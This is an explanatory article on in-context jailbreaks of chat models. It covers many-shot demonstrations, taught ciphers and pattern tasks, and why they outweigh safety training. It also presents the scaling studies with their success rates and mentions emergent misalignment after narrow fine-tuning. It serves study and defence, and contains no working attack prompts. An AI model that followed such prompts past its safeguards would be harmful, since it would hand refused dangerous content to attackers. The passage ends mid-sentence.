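# In-context jailbreaks of commercial chat models: why they work, how they spread and whether to publish them

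## What is an in-context jailbreak?

An in-context jailbreak is a prompt that uses an AI chat model's ability to learn from the prompt's text to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and other serious harms. A "jailbreak" is any way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards. An in-context jailbreak does this by including something for the model to learn, such as a run of examples or an unfamiliar code, and what the model learns outweighs its training to refuse. The attacker changes nothing inside the model and needs only the ordinary chat box or its programming interface.

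Developers cannot simply remove the ability that these jailbreaks exploit, because it is also one of the most useful things about the models. Someone who pastes in two old invoices and asks for a third in the same format relies on it.

### Predicting the next word

Every chat model is built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the program over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until it predicts well which token comes next. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character; Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its model Claude. To write an answer, the model predicts one token, the software adds that token to the text, and the model predicts again. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice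 is, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

The model can base its prediction only on its weights and the text in its context window. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and Anthropic compares it to a "working memory". Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that at every turn of a conversation, the software sends the model the whole history along with the new message. The model therefore predicts each new reply partly from its own earlier answers.

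The context window of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, held 2,048 tokens, or about five pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that 2026 model, about five hundred times as many, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for several current models. A million tokens would hold about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. Most people use this space for contracts or computer code, but an attacker can fill it with examples.

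### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a prompt lists three labelled items (cherry, left; spinach, right; plum, left), followed by "turnip" with no label. A capable model fills in "right". It has inferred from the three labelled items that fruit goes left and vegetables go right. The rule doesn't carry over to a new conversation without those items, because the model's weights haven't changed.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, gives the standard account of in-context learning. It contrasts in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt, with fine-tuning, where developers update the model's weights, typically on thousands of examples. It distinguishes three settings by the number of worked examples, or "shots", in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt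 adds one example, and a few-shot prompt holds as many as fit, which for GPT-3 meant between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few.

Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the model, the smallest with 125 million weights compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and found that examples in the prompt often helped larger models more. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining. The difference hardly matters in practice for a jailbreak, because in both cases the prompt changes what the model does next.

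The ability was limited as of February 2026, when *CL-bench* tested whether models could acquire new knowledge from a supplied text and apply it correctly. The best performer, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. This result doesn't cover the much stronger models released since. The tasks were also far harder than continuing a pattern, which is all that many in-context jailbreaks require.

### Refusal as a learned tendency

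A model that has only been pretrained continues text, with no particular tendency to help or refuse. Developers teach it to do both in later training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they ranked higher. Anthropic describes the goal as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, and counts politely refusing to aid a dangerous or unethical act as part of "harmless". Developers also fine-tune models directly on harmful requests paired with refusals. The part of this later training that teaches refusal, among other things, is called safety training.

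Safety training adjusts the weights so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation after requests that resemble those in the training data. It doesn't install a rule such as "if the request concerns explosives, stop". The resemblance can be crude. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took models straight from pretraining and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. When the safety examples used the usual format, a stock apology followed by an explanation of the refusal, a small Llama model from Meta complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in two test sets. But it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, and it answered only 39% of the questions in a third set, which were harmless but worded to sound dangerous.

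Kim and Kim then cut the apology from the safety examples, kept the explanation, and trained the model again. It now answered 71% of the harmless questions, while its compliance with harmful ones stayed at 2% in one set and rose to 6% in the other. Rewording 256 examples had changed which questions the model refused. Commercial models are trained on far more safety data and presumably distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones better, but they still learn the distinction from examples.

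Unlike a fixed rule, a model can also give different decisions on the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests, with no attack added, to four open models of modest size. Larsen repeated each request under 20 settings, varying only the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the decision changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance for 18% to 28% of the requests. Decisions changed most on requests for copyrighted material and very little on those about self-harm. Some of the changes were noise from the automated judge that labelled the answers.

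*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one internal signal that marks a request as harmful and a separate one that produces the refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the harm signal remained. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without hiding the harm from the model.

In a review covering 116 distinct jailbreak attacks, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that current models resist straightforward harmful prompts better than earlier models did, but that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks.

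### The model and the product around it

Most people use a model through a product, and the company behind it has usually put further safeguards around the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes the common ones in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025). A system prompt, which the company or an application developer places ahead of the user's text, gives the model standing instructions. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the request, the answer or both, and can block either. Staff or software monitor logs for signs of abuse, and the company can ban an account, demand proof of identity or limit the number of queries.

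These layers work at different times. The system prompt, like safety training, influences what the model writes. A classifier can stop an answer the model has already produced. Monitoring may catch an attacker only after a jailbreak has worked, which is still useful if the attacker needed many attempts or planned to come back.

Anthropic's releases of June 2026 illustrate the distinction clearly. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, but Fable 5 has safety classifiers and is on general sale, while Mythos 5 lacks them and is available only to approved customers. If a Fable 5 user gets no answer, the model may have written a refusal or a classifier may have declined the request. A claim that somebody "jailbroke" a named system should therefore include which layers were switched on. A prompt that works on a model in a laboratory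 may fail on the same model in a commercial product, where it must also get past the classifier.

### Neighbouring kinds of attack

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, defines a jailbreak formally. Let P be a harmful request that the model M would refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that the model's answer, M(T(P)), fulfils P. The judge has to assess the answer against P because T(P) may look nothing like it. The definition doesn't specify what T does, and this varies between kinds of jailbreak. In an in-context jailbreak, T adds material for the model to learn from.

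Persuasion and role-play instead exploit habits the model learned in training, above all its readiness to follow instructions, and teach it nothing new. The attacker argues that the request is legitimate, or asks the model to speak as a character without scruples. NIST classifies role-play as a "competing objectives" attack, one that sets a model's capabilities against its safety goals.

To make a machine-optimised string, a program repeatedly alters a sequence of tokens, keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more likely, until the string suppresses refusal. The result often means nothing to a human reader. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) divides all jailbreaks into these token-level attacks and prompt-level attacks, which work through meaning and which a person can usually read. In-context jailbreaks are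 mostly prompt-level.

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who types in the hostile text. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while doing a job for the user. NIST points out that this user is often the victim.

Specialists disagree about where to draw the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition calls a jailbreak a direct prompting attack, meaning one that comes from the system's main user, but it also describes jailbreaks that arrive inside injected documents. Mia and colleagues take a tidier approach and classify hostile text separately by how it enters the system and what it aims to do. On their definition, an injection is also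 a jailbreak only if it gets the system past an explicit safety policy. Planted text that only diverts an email assistant to another permitted task is an injection but not a jailbreak.

"In-context" describes an attack's mechanism, so it can combine with any route. A document planted by a stranger may contain examples for the model to imitate, which makes it both a prompt injection and an in-context jailbreak. Role-play becomes a mixed case when the attacker includes sample dialogue for the character. So do attacks spread over a long conversation, since the model's earlier answers stay in its context and can serve as examples for the next one. An attack written in a cipher is in-context if the prompt explains a new cipher and the model then uses it, but not if the model already knows the cipher from pretraining. An attack is still in-context when a computer program writes the examples, because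 that changes only how the attack was found.

Published classifications treat these attacks inconsistently. *JailBound* (2026) has one class for attacks by demonstration and another for hybrids that combine several tactics. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by dominant mechanism, and in-context learning is not among them. Names vary too. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 932 papers on attacks and found one well-known method under 29 different names. Any count of in-context jailbreaks in the literature will therefore depend heavily on the classification and names used.

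Researchers have described three main kinds of in-context jailbreak. In repeated demonstrations, the user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with requests, and the model continues in the same way. In taught codes, the user explains a new way of writing in the prompt, so that the request and the answer no longer look like the text on which the model's safety training worked. In reframed pattern tasks, the user presents the request as a pattern to complete, and the correct completion is content the model would otherwise refuse to write.

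## Why can text in a prompt outweigh safety training?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for in-context jailbreaks, with different implications for how developers should respond. If safety training simply missed some kinds of text, more varied training data should help. If examples work as evidence about how the assistant behaves, developers need to reduce each example's influence on the model. And if a long prompt weakens refusals whatever it contains, screening out harmful examples will achieve little. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best-known explanation a "prominent hypothesis" and says the causes are still "insufficiently understood".

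### Gaps and conflicts in training

The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes that safety training fails in two ways, through competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives are a conflict between things the model has learned to do. Predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very improbable continuation of the text so far. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, with a formula that rewarded the answers people preferred. The formula also penalised the model for drifting from its pretrained version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so training traded safety off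 against other aims from the start.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, including formats and codes that people rarely use to ask questions. A model may answer a harmful request in one of these forms because it learned to read that form in pretraining but never learned to refuse requests written in it.

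Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' own safety testing. They sent each request in 30 ways, including unchanged. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the unchanged requests and Claude with none. One attack built on competing objectives added rules about wording that left little room for a refusal, and GPT-4 then complied with 25%. When the researchers inverted the rules, it complied with none. The meaning of the rules must have mattered, since adding text alone did not make GPT-4 comply.

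In a test of mismatched generalisation, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests written in a standard text encoding, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 3%. The weaker model's low rate owed little to safer design, since 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play, but that training didn't protect it from other methods, at least one of which worked for each of the 32 requests.

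This evidence is circumstantial. The companies kept their training data and weights private, so Wei and colleagues could offer only what they call "indirect confirmation". The models they tested are also long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

Mismatched generalisation explains taught codes well, since a cipher the user has just invented can't have appeared in the safety data. It fits less well with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while an internal signal still marks the request as harmful. Those cases look more like competing objectives, because the model has detected the harm but something else has overridden the refusal.

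Repeated demonstrations are harder to classify. The examples are in ordinary language, much like the text in safety training, and they need not include any instruction. Pretraining may push the model towards continuing the pattern while safety training pushes it towards refusing, but this conflict doesn't explain why two examples might fail where two hundred succeed, or how much difference more safety training would make.

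### The prompt as evidence

The Bayesian account offers a way to calculate that balance. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers and documents, and a model predicts the next word better if it can identify which kind it is continuing. On this account, everything in the prompt is evidence about the kind of text it is. If the prompt shows an assistant answering many harmful questions, that is evidence that the assistant will answer the next one too.

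Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the ideal way to update a belief on new evidence. Take two hypotheses: that the text shows an assistant that complies with everything, and that it shows one that refuses harmful requests. The prior odds are the odds in favour of the compliant assistant before any examples. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an example would be if the assistant were the compliant one. If every example carries the same independent weight, the odds after n examples are:

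posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

If safety training sets the prior odds of the compliant hypothesis at 1 to 1,000, and each example is twice as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative, each example doubles the odds.

| Examples | Odds of a compliant assistant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
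| 15 | about 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | about 1,049 to 1 | 99.9% |

These invented numbers illustrate the pattern. The first five examples barely change the probability, but the next ten raise it from 3% to 97%, so a developer who tested only short prompts would think the model was safe.

In this calculation, it matters a great deal whether safety training lowers the prior odds of a compliant assistant or weakens the evidence in each example. If training makes the compliant assistant a thousand times less likely at the outset, the prior odds fall to 1 in a million, and the attacker needs 20 examples to reach even odds, only ten more than before. If training instead leaves the prior alone and cuts the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.1, the attacker needs 73 examples, and at a ratio of exactly 1 no number would be enough.

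An early theoretical version came from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights. The main assumption is that each further sentence from the ill-behaved source adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence distinguishing it from the well-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues prove that if this holds, some prompt can bring the model as close as one likes to the ill-behaved source for any α above zero. They conclude that training which reduces a behaviour without removing it is not safe against hostile prompts.

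The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists, but not that it would fit in a context window or get past a product's other safeguards. Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs, in Meta's LLaMA models, that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behaviour easier to distinguish from the model's other behaviour. If so, safety training could lower the prior probability of undesired behaviour while increasing the effect of each bad example in the prompt.

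In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real models. They used Bayes' rule to derive a formula for how the probability of the demonstrated behaviour should rise with the number of examples. The formula has separate terms for the prior, the probability of an example under each hypothesis, and how much the model learns from each example. Fitting the formula to a model's measured behaviour gives an estimate of each term.

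They first trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned each model on only one source. With enough fine-tuning, the estimated prior shifted abruptly to that source, though larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other sources largely intact. Direct preference optimisation, another common method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, altered more of that knowledge.

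Arora and colleagues then tested published models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released both before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns it into an assistant. The tuned version had a lower prior on unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. In this model, training had made unsafe behaviour less expected at the start of a conversation without making it much harder to learn from the prompt.

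The Bayesian formula's fit to real models is compatible with Bayesian learning but doesn't prove it, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for an ordinary logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, which other researchers had used. Most of the differences were not significant. The Bayesian formula did extrapolate better on the artificial data. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points, the formula's error on the rest was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative.

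Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* gives a less specific explanation, treating an attack with many examples as a special case of in-context learning. It reports that performance on harmless tasks follows the same kind of power law as the jailbreak. This supports the view that the model learns from the examples, but many theories of learning would predict the same pattern.

### Where real models depart from the calculation

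In the toy case, the hundredth example counts as much as the first. Real models learn more slowly than that. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, kept the Bayesian framework and added a discount for later examples. In simplified notation, their formula is:

log odds = log prior odds + g × N^(1−d)

N is the number of examples, g is the strength of the evidence and d is the discount. When d is zero, the formula reduces to the toy calculation. When d is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the same attacker would need 100 examples instead of ten to reach even odds. The change from refusal to compliance still follows an S-shaped curve, with a tipping point one can calculate in advance.

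Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes/no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers consistent with the trait. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers inside the model as it runs. Steering towards a trait reduced the number of examples needed and steering away increased it, as changing the prior should. This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers intervened on the model instead of only fitting a curve. But answering "yes" to a statement about manipulating people is very different from giving usable help with a crime, and the models were small.

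Other tests give stronger evidence against the Bayesian account. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether models satisfy the martingale property, a requirement for Bayesian learners. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin, then makes up 50 more and adds them to the prompt. The invented tosses carry no new information about the coin, so the model's forecast, averaged over many such inventions, should not change. In three experiments with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings, especially when the run of invented data was long. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's should.

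Falck and colleagues' result may matter for jailbreaks spread over a conversation, though this is a conjecture because they did not study refusals. If a chat model drifts when it rereads its own earlier answers, a conversation could move away from refusal faster than the user's text alone would justify.

Researchers also disagree about whether safety training changes only the prior. In the workshop paper *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tried to undo safety training using only examples in the prompt. The attack worked readily on Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, two small open chat models, but failed on Llama models. The examples made a harmful answer from the Llama models more probable, but only up to a plateau, and Xhonneux and colleagues judged those models safe even with a very large number of examples.

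The toy calculation can't produce such a plateau, because its probability keeps rising towards certainty. A plateau could arise if later examples stopped adding evidence, or if training had made harmful text improbable even under the compliant hypothesis, so that the model would still rarely write it when the examples strongly favoured that hypothesis. Either way, training would have done more than lower the prior. That seems to conflict with what Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, though differences between the models or the test material could explain the conflict.

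Targeted training can also reduce how much each example counts. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on examples of the attack, paired with suitable refusals, substantially flattened the relationship between the number of examples and the attack's success. The most plausible reading of these studies is that ordinary instruction tuning mostly changes the model's prior, and that developers can also reduce the weight of the evidence in the prompt if they train for it. Both results are consistent with the Bayesian account, which doesn't imply that a longer prompt must always overcome training.

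### Does length matter more than content?

All of these explanations assume that the model responds to the prompt's content. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, which found that an attack's success depended mainly on the prompt's length. They placed up to 128,000 tokens of material ahead of 50 clearly harmful requests and measured how often several Llama and Qwen models complied. To vary the number of examples at a fixed length, they used 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples.

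Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers. The harmless examples weakened the Llama models' refusals at least as much as the harmful ones had. Ordinary prose, meaningless filler and repetitions of a single example also worked, sometimes better than harmful examples. They concluded that context length is the main factor, and that the models are not specifically learning a harmful pattern.

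The Bayesian account can partly explain the result with harmless questions, because a run of hundreds of answers without a refusal is some evidence of an assistant that answers everything. The result with meaningless filler is much harder to explain, because filler contains no assistant and so should provide almost no evidence about whether one would comply. Adding examples also made the attack less effective over part of the range, whereas steadily accumulating evidence should have made it more effective.

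Kim and colleagues point instead to models' general difficulty with long prompts. Earlier research had found that models perform worse on long contexts and use the middle of a prompt less reliably than its beginning and end. On this view, refusal becomes inconsistent as the prompt grows, just as other abilities do.

Most of the prompts in Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, opened with a hostile instruction that already pushed the model towards compliance. With a neutral instruction, the models largely resisted. The experiments therefore show that filler can weaken refusals already under attack, not that any long document makes a model unsafe. The results also come mostly from open models. Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models because they could not turn off the safety filters, but included Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose filters they could disable.

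Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the model became more vulnerable with harmful examples and stayed robust with harmless ones, much as the Bayesian account implies. After tuning, however, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. So its sensitivity to harmless filler seems to come at least partly from the later training, not just from the model's basic design. One possible reason is that developers had taught refusal mostly on short prompts, and it carried over poorly to long ones. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation, in which the unfamiliar feature is the prompt's length instead of its language or code. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say the mechanism remains unclear.

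### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Examples can also affect behaviour that they don't demonstrate. Researchers first noticed this in fine-tuning, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original case, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

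Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that a set of narrow bad examples in a prompt can also lead models to misbehave on unrelated questions. This is hard to explain if in-context jailbreaks work by getting the model to copy a format or topic, because the bad behaviour spread well beyond both.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation that fits both versions in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. What the Assistant does is then evidence of what sort of character it is. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious or careless in other ways. Writing the same code for a security class doesn't suggest this, which would explain why the course material did so little harm.

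This is close to the Bayesian account, with characters as the hypotheses. It also suggests why the effect is broad, since a character has many traits and evidence for one shifts expectations about the rest. As some support, Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who identified patterns inside models for traits such as "evil" and found that training data, system prompts and examples in the context could all strengthen or weaken them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a set of persona-related patterns that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. The same intervention might not stop the effect when it comes from a prompt, but the experiment shows what a causal test could look like.

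Some jailbreaks don't fit the persona explanation. Machine-optimised strings of nonsense can make a model comply, but Marks and colleagues doubt that they do so by leading the model to predict a more compliant Assistant. They suggest that the string exploits a fault in the model, which still simulates the Assistant, but badly. The meaningless filler in Kim and colleagues' experiments is hard to explain for the same reason. Marks and colleagues may be right, but treating awkward cases as faults makes the persona explanation harder to refute. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

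### Telling the explanations apart

The dispute over length would be the easiest to settle. Researchers could compare equally long prompts containing examples of compliance, examples of refusal or neutral prose, all without hostile instructions. If the prompt works as evidence, examples of refusal should make the model refuse more, and neutral prose should change little. If length is the cause, all three should weaken refusals about equally. A mixed result is possible, because a long prompt could both supply evidence and make refusal less reliable.

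To test for a change in the prior, researchers can compare versions of one model from successive stages of training. A curve that starts lower but rises in the same way would mean that training had changed only the prior, while a flatter curve would mean that it had weakened the evidence in each example. Outsiders can make this comparison with open models that have more than one published version, but only the companies have the earlier versions of the leading commercial models.

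A training experiment could help distinguish competing objectives from mismatched generalisation. A developer could add refusals of requests in an unfamiliar form, such as a newly taught code, to the safety data. If the weakness came from a gap in coverage, the model should start refusing requests in that form, and the developer could then check whether it also refuses requests in forms left out of the data. If the model kept complying despite having learned to refuse in that form, a conflict between objectives would be the better explanation.

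Looking inside the models could help if researchers intervene as well as observe. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts produce distinguishable internal patterns in several open models, but they caution that a layer where the difference is clear may not be the one that causes the jailbreak. A stronger test would block the persona-related patterns while a model reads examples of compliance. If this stopped the examples from working but meaningless filler still worked, the two would have to act through different mechanisms, and a defence against one might not work against the other.

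## How does the effect grow with the number of examples?

If a prompt works as evidence, the first few examples should have almost no effect and the next few should have a large one. Researchers began to measure this in 2023, when a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, enough for ten or twenty examples. Within about a year, some windows held a million tokens and experiments had grown to 256 examples. The most complete measurements date from that period and describe models that their developers have since replaced.

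### The first few-shot tests

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts with one to 20 examples, each showing an assistant complying with a harmful request other than the one being tested. It tried these prompts on three small open models and GPT-4, using requests from AdvBench, a public set of about 500. The first author is not the Wei who co-wrote *Jailbroken*.

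The researchers reported the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the refused content. A program searched each answer for stock refusal phrases, and a language model fine-tuned for the purpose assessed whether the answer was harmful. When the two disagreed, a person decided. The results below are averages over three runs. A dash marks a prompt that was not run, usually because it would not fit in the model's context window.

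| Examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

On AdvBench, five examples barely changed GPT-4's compliance rate, but with ten it complied with nearly half the requests. On HarmBench, another public test set, the rate rose less, from 11% with no examples to 65% with 20. One reason may be that the requests in the examples came from AdvBench, so they were more similar to its questions than to HarmBench's.

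Wei and colleagues also derived how many examples are enough. Like Wolf and colleagues, they treat the model as a mixture of a harmful source of text, with weight λ, and a safe one. They assume that each harmful answer in the prompt is more probable under the harmful source by at least a factor of e^Δ, and that earlier examples don't change what either source would write. The model's expected harmfulness then comes within ε of the harmful source's once the number of examples, k, satisfies:

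k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

Safety training makes λ smaller, but the formula depends only on the logarithm of λ, so even a large cut adds only a fixed number to the examples the attack needs, as in the toy calculation with Bayes' rule. Wei and colleagues did not estimate λ or Δ for any real model, so their experiments illustrate the theorem but do not test it.

### From five examples to 256

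In April 2024 Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of an attack they called many-shot jailbreaking, using up to 256 examples. They ran most of the tests on Anthropic's own Claude 2.0 and compared it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The basic attack needed API access, because chat apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented dialogue history.

The tests covered misuse, personality and insults. For misuse, the model received requests for violent or hateful material, deception, discrimination and regulated content, such as material about drugs or gambling. The personality tests were yes/no questions where one answer indicates a trait such as psychopathy. In the insult tests, the researchers asked harmless questions and checked whether the model answered rudely. A classifier trained to recognise refusals determined whether an attempt had succeeded.

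The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On the misuse requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens long. In the deception category, a prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Claude 2.0 came to give the malign personality answers and the insults almost every time, and about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the malign personality answers.

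Jailbreaking Claude 2.0 seems to have taken more examples than jailbreaking GPT-4 did in Wei and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different requests and different judges. The number of examples an attack needs depends on both, so a threshold from one study can't be applied to another.

Some members of the Anthropic team ran what the team calls an unofficial replication on HarmBench, using separately written code and again testing Claude 2.0. Many-shot jailbreaking had a higher success rate than any other technique in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin. The separate code guards against a programming mistake, but the replication is a weaker check on assumptions that colleagues share.

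### The power law

Success rates are a poor measure of the effect of the first few examples. If those examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a billion to one in a million, a tester who tries a hundred times will record 0% before and after, and conclude that nothing has changed.

Anthropic's researchers therefore also measured the probability of a harmful answer directly. They placed the examples and the request before a harmful answer from a prepared set and recorded the probability that the model assigned to that answer. They reported the negative logarithm of this probability, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the answer becomes less likely. A rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a million lowers the figure from 20.7 to 13.8, a change that the success rate did not show. The study left out Google's models because the method requires access to a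 model's probabilities, which were not available for them.

On every kind of behaviour they tested, the researchers found the same relationship, averaged over many requests:

−ln P(harmful answer, given n examples) ≈ C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the height at which the curve starts, the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is its lower limit. When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and α is the steepness of that line.

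A power law has strongly diminishing returns. With α at 0.5 and K at zero, the attacker has to quadruple the number of examples to halve the negative log-probability. Going from 1 example to 4 halves it, and so does going from 64 to 256.

If K is above zero, the probability can't exceed e^(−K), however many examples the prompt contains. A K of 2.3 would limit it to about 10%. The plateau that Xhonneux and colleagues saw in Llama models would look like a limit of this kind on such a chart.

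A regular curve lets developers measure the effect with short prompts and forecast what longer ones will do, before any harmful answer has appeared. But the forecast depends on the formula they choose. When Arora and colleagues compared several curves on real models, a power law fitted about as well as the others, and curves that agree over the measured range can diverge beyond it.

The measure also mixes the model's willingness to comply with its ability to predict the wording of the answer. A model that is fully willing to insult people can still phrase an insult in many ways, so it gives any one prepared insult a low probability. A falling curve on such a task may mean that the model has become more willing, or that it has picked up the vocabulary and length of the answers in the examples. The yes/no personality questions avoid this problem because there is hardly any wording to learn.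 On those questions, the results for all five models followed a power law once the prompt held enough examples.

### Harmless tasks and larger models

To find out whether jailbreaking is a special process, Anthropic's researchers ran the same measurement on six ordinary question sets covering logic, general knowledge and common sense. The probability of the right answer improved along power laws on these sets too.

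The researchers also studied a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Two mechanisms in this model produced power laws of the same kind. The researchers left for later work the question of whether either mechanism operates in a full-sized model.

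Model size made a difference. Anthropic fitted the formula to several models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had gone through reinforcement learning. On many tasks the larger ones had a larger α, meaning that they learned faster from the prompt and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. A small change in α goes a long way. Take C as 8 and K as zero, and ask how many examples bring the negative log-probability down to 1. With α at 0.5 the answer is 64, and with α at 0.75 it is 16. (These constants are invented, as are all those in the worked examples below.)

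### What further training changed

Anthropic used the formula to measure how safety training affects the attack. The researchers took snapshots of a model during its ordinary training, first in supervised fine-tuning on sample dialogues and then in reinforcement learning, and fitted a curve to each. C rose as training went on, meaning the model became less likely to misbehave when it had seen few or no examples. But α did not fall, and K did not change significantly.

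The consequence follows from a line of algebra. Suppose n examples achieve a certain effect before training, and training then doubles C. To get the same effect the attacker needs m examples, where

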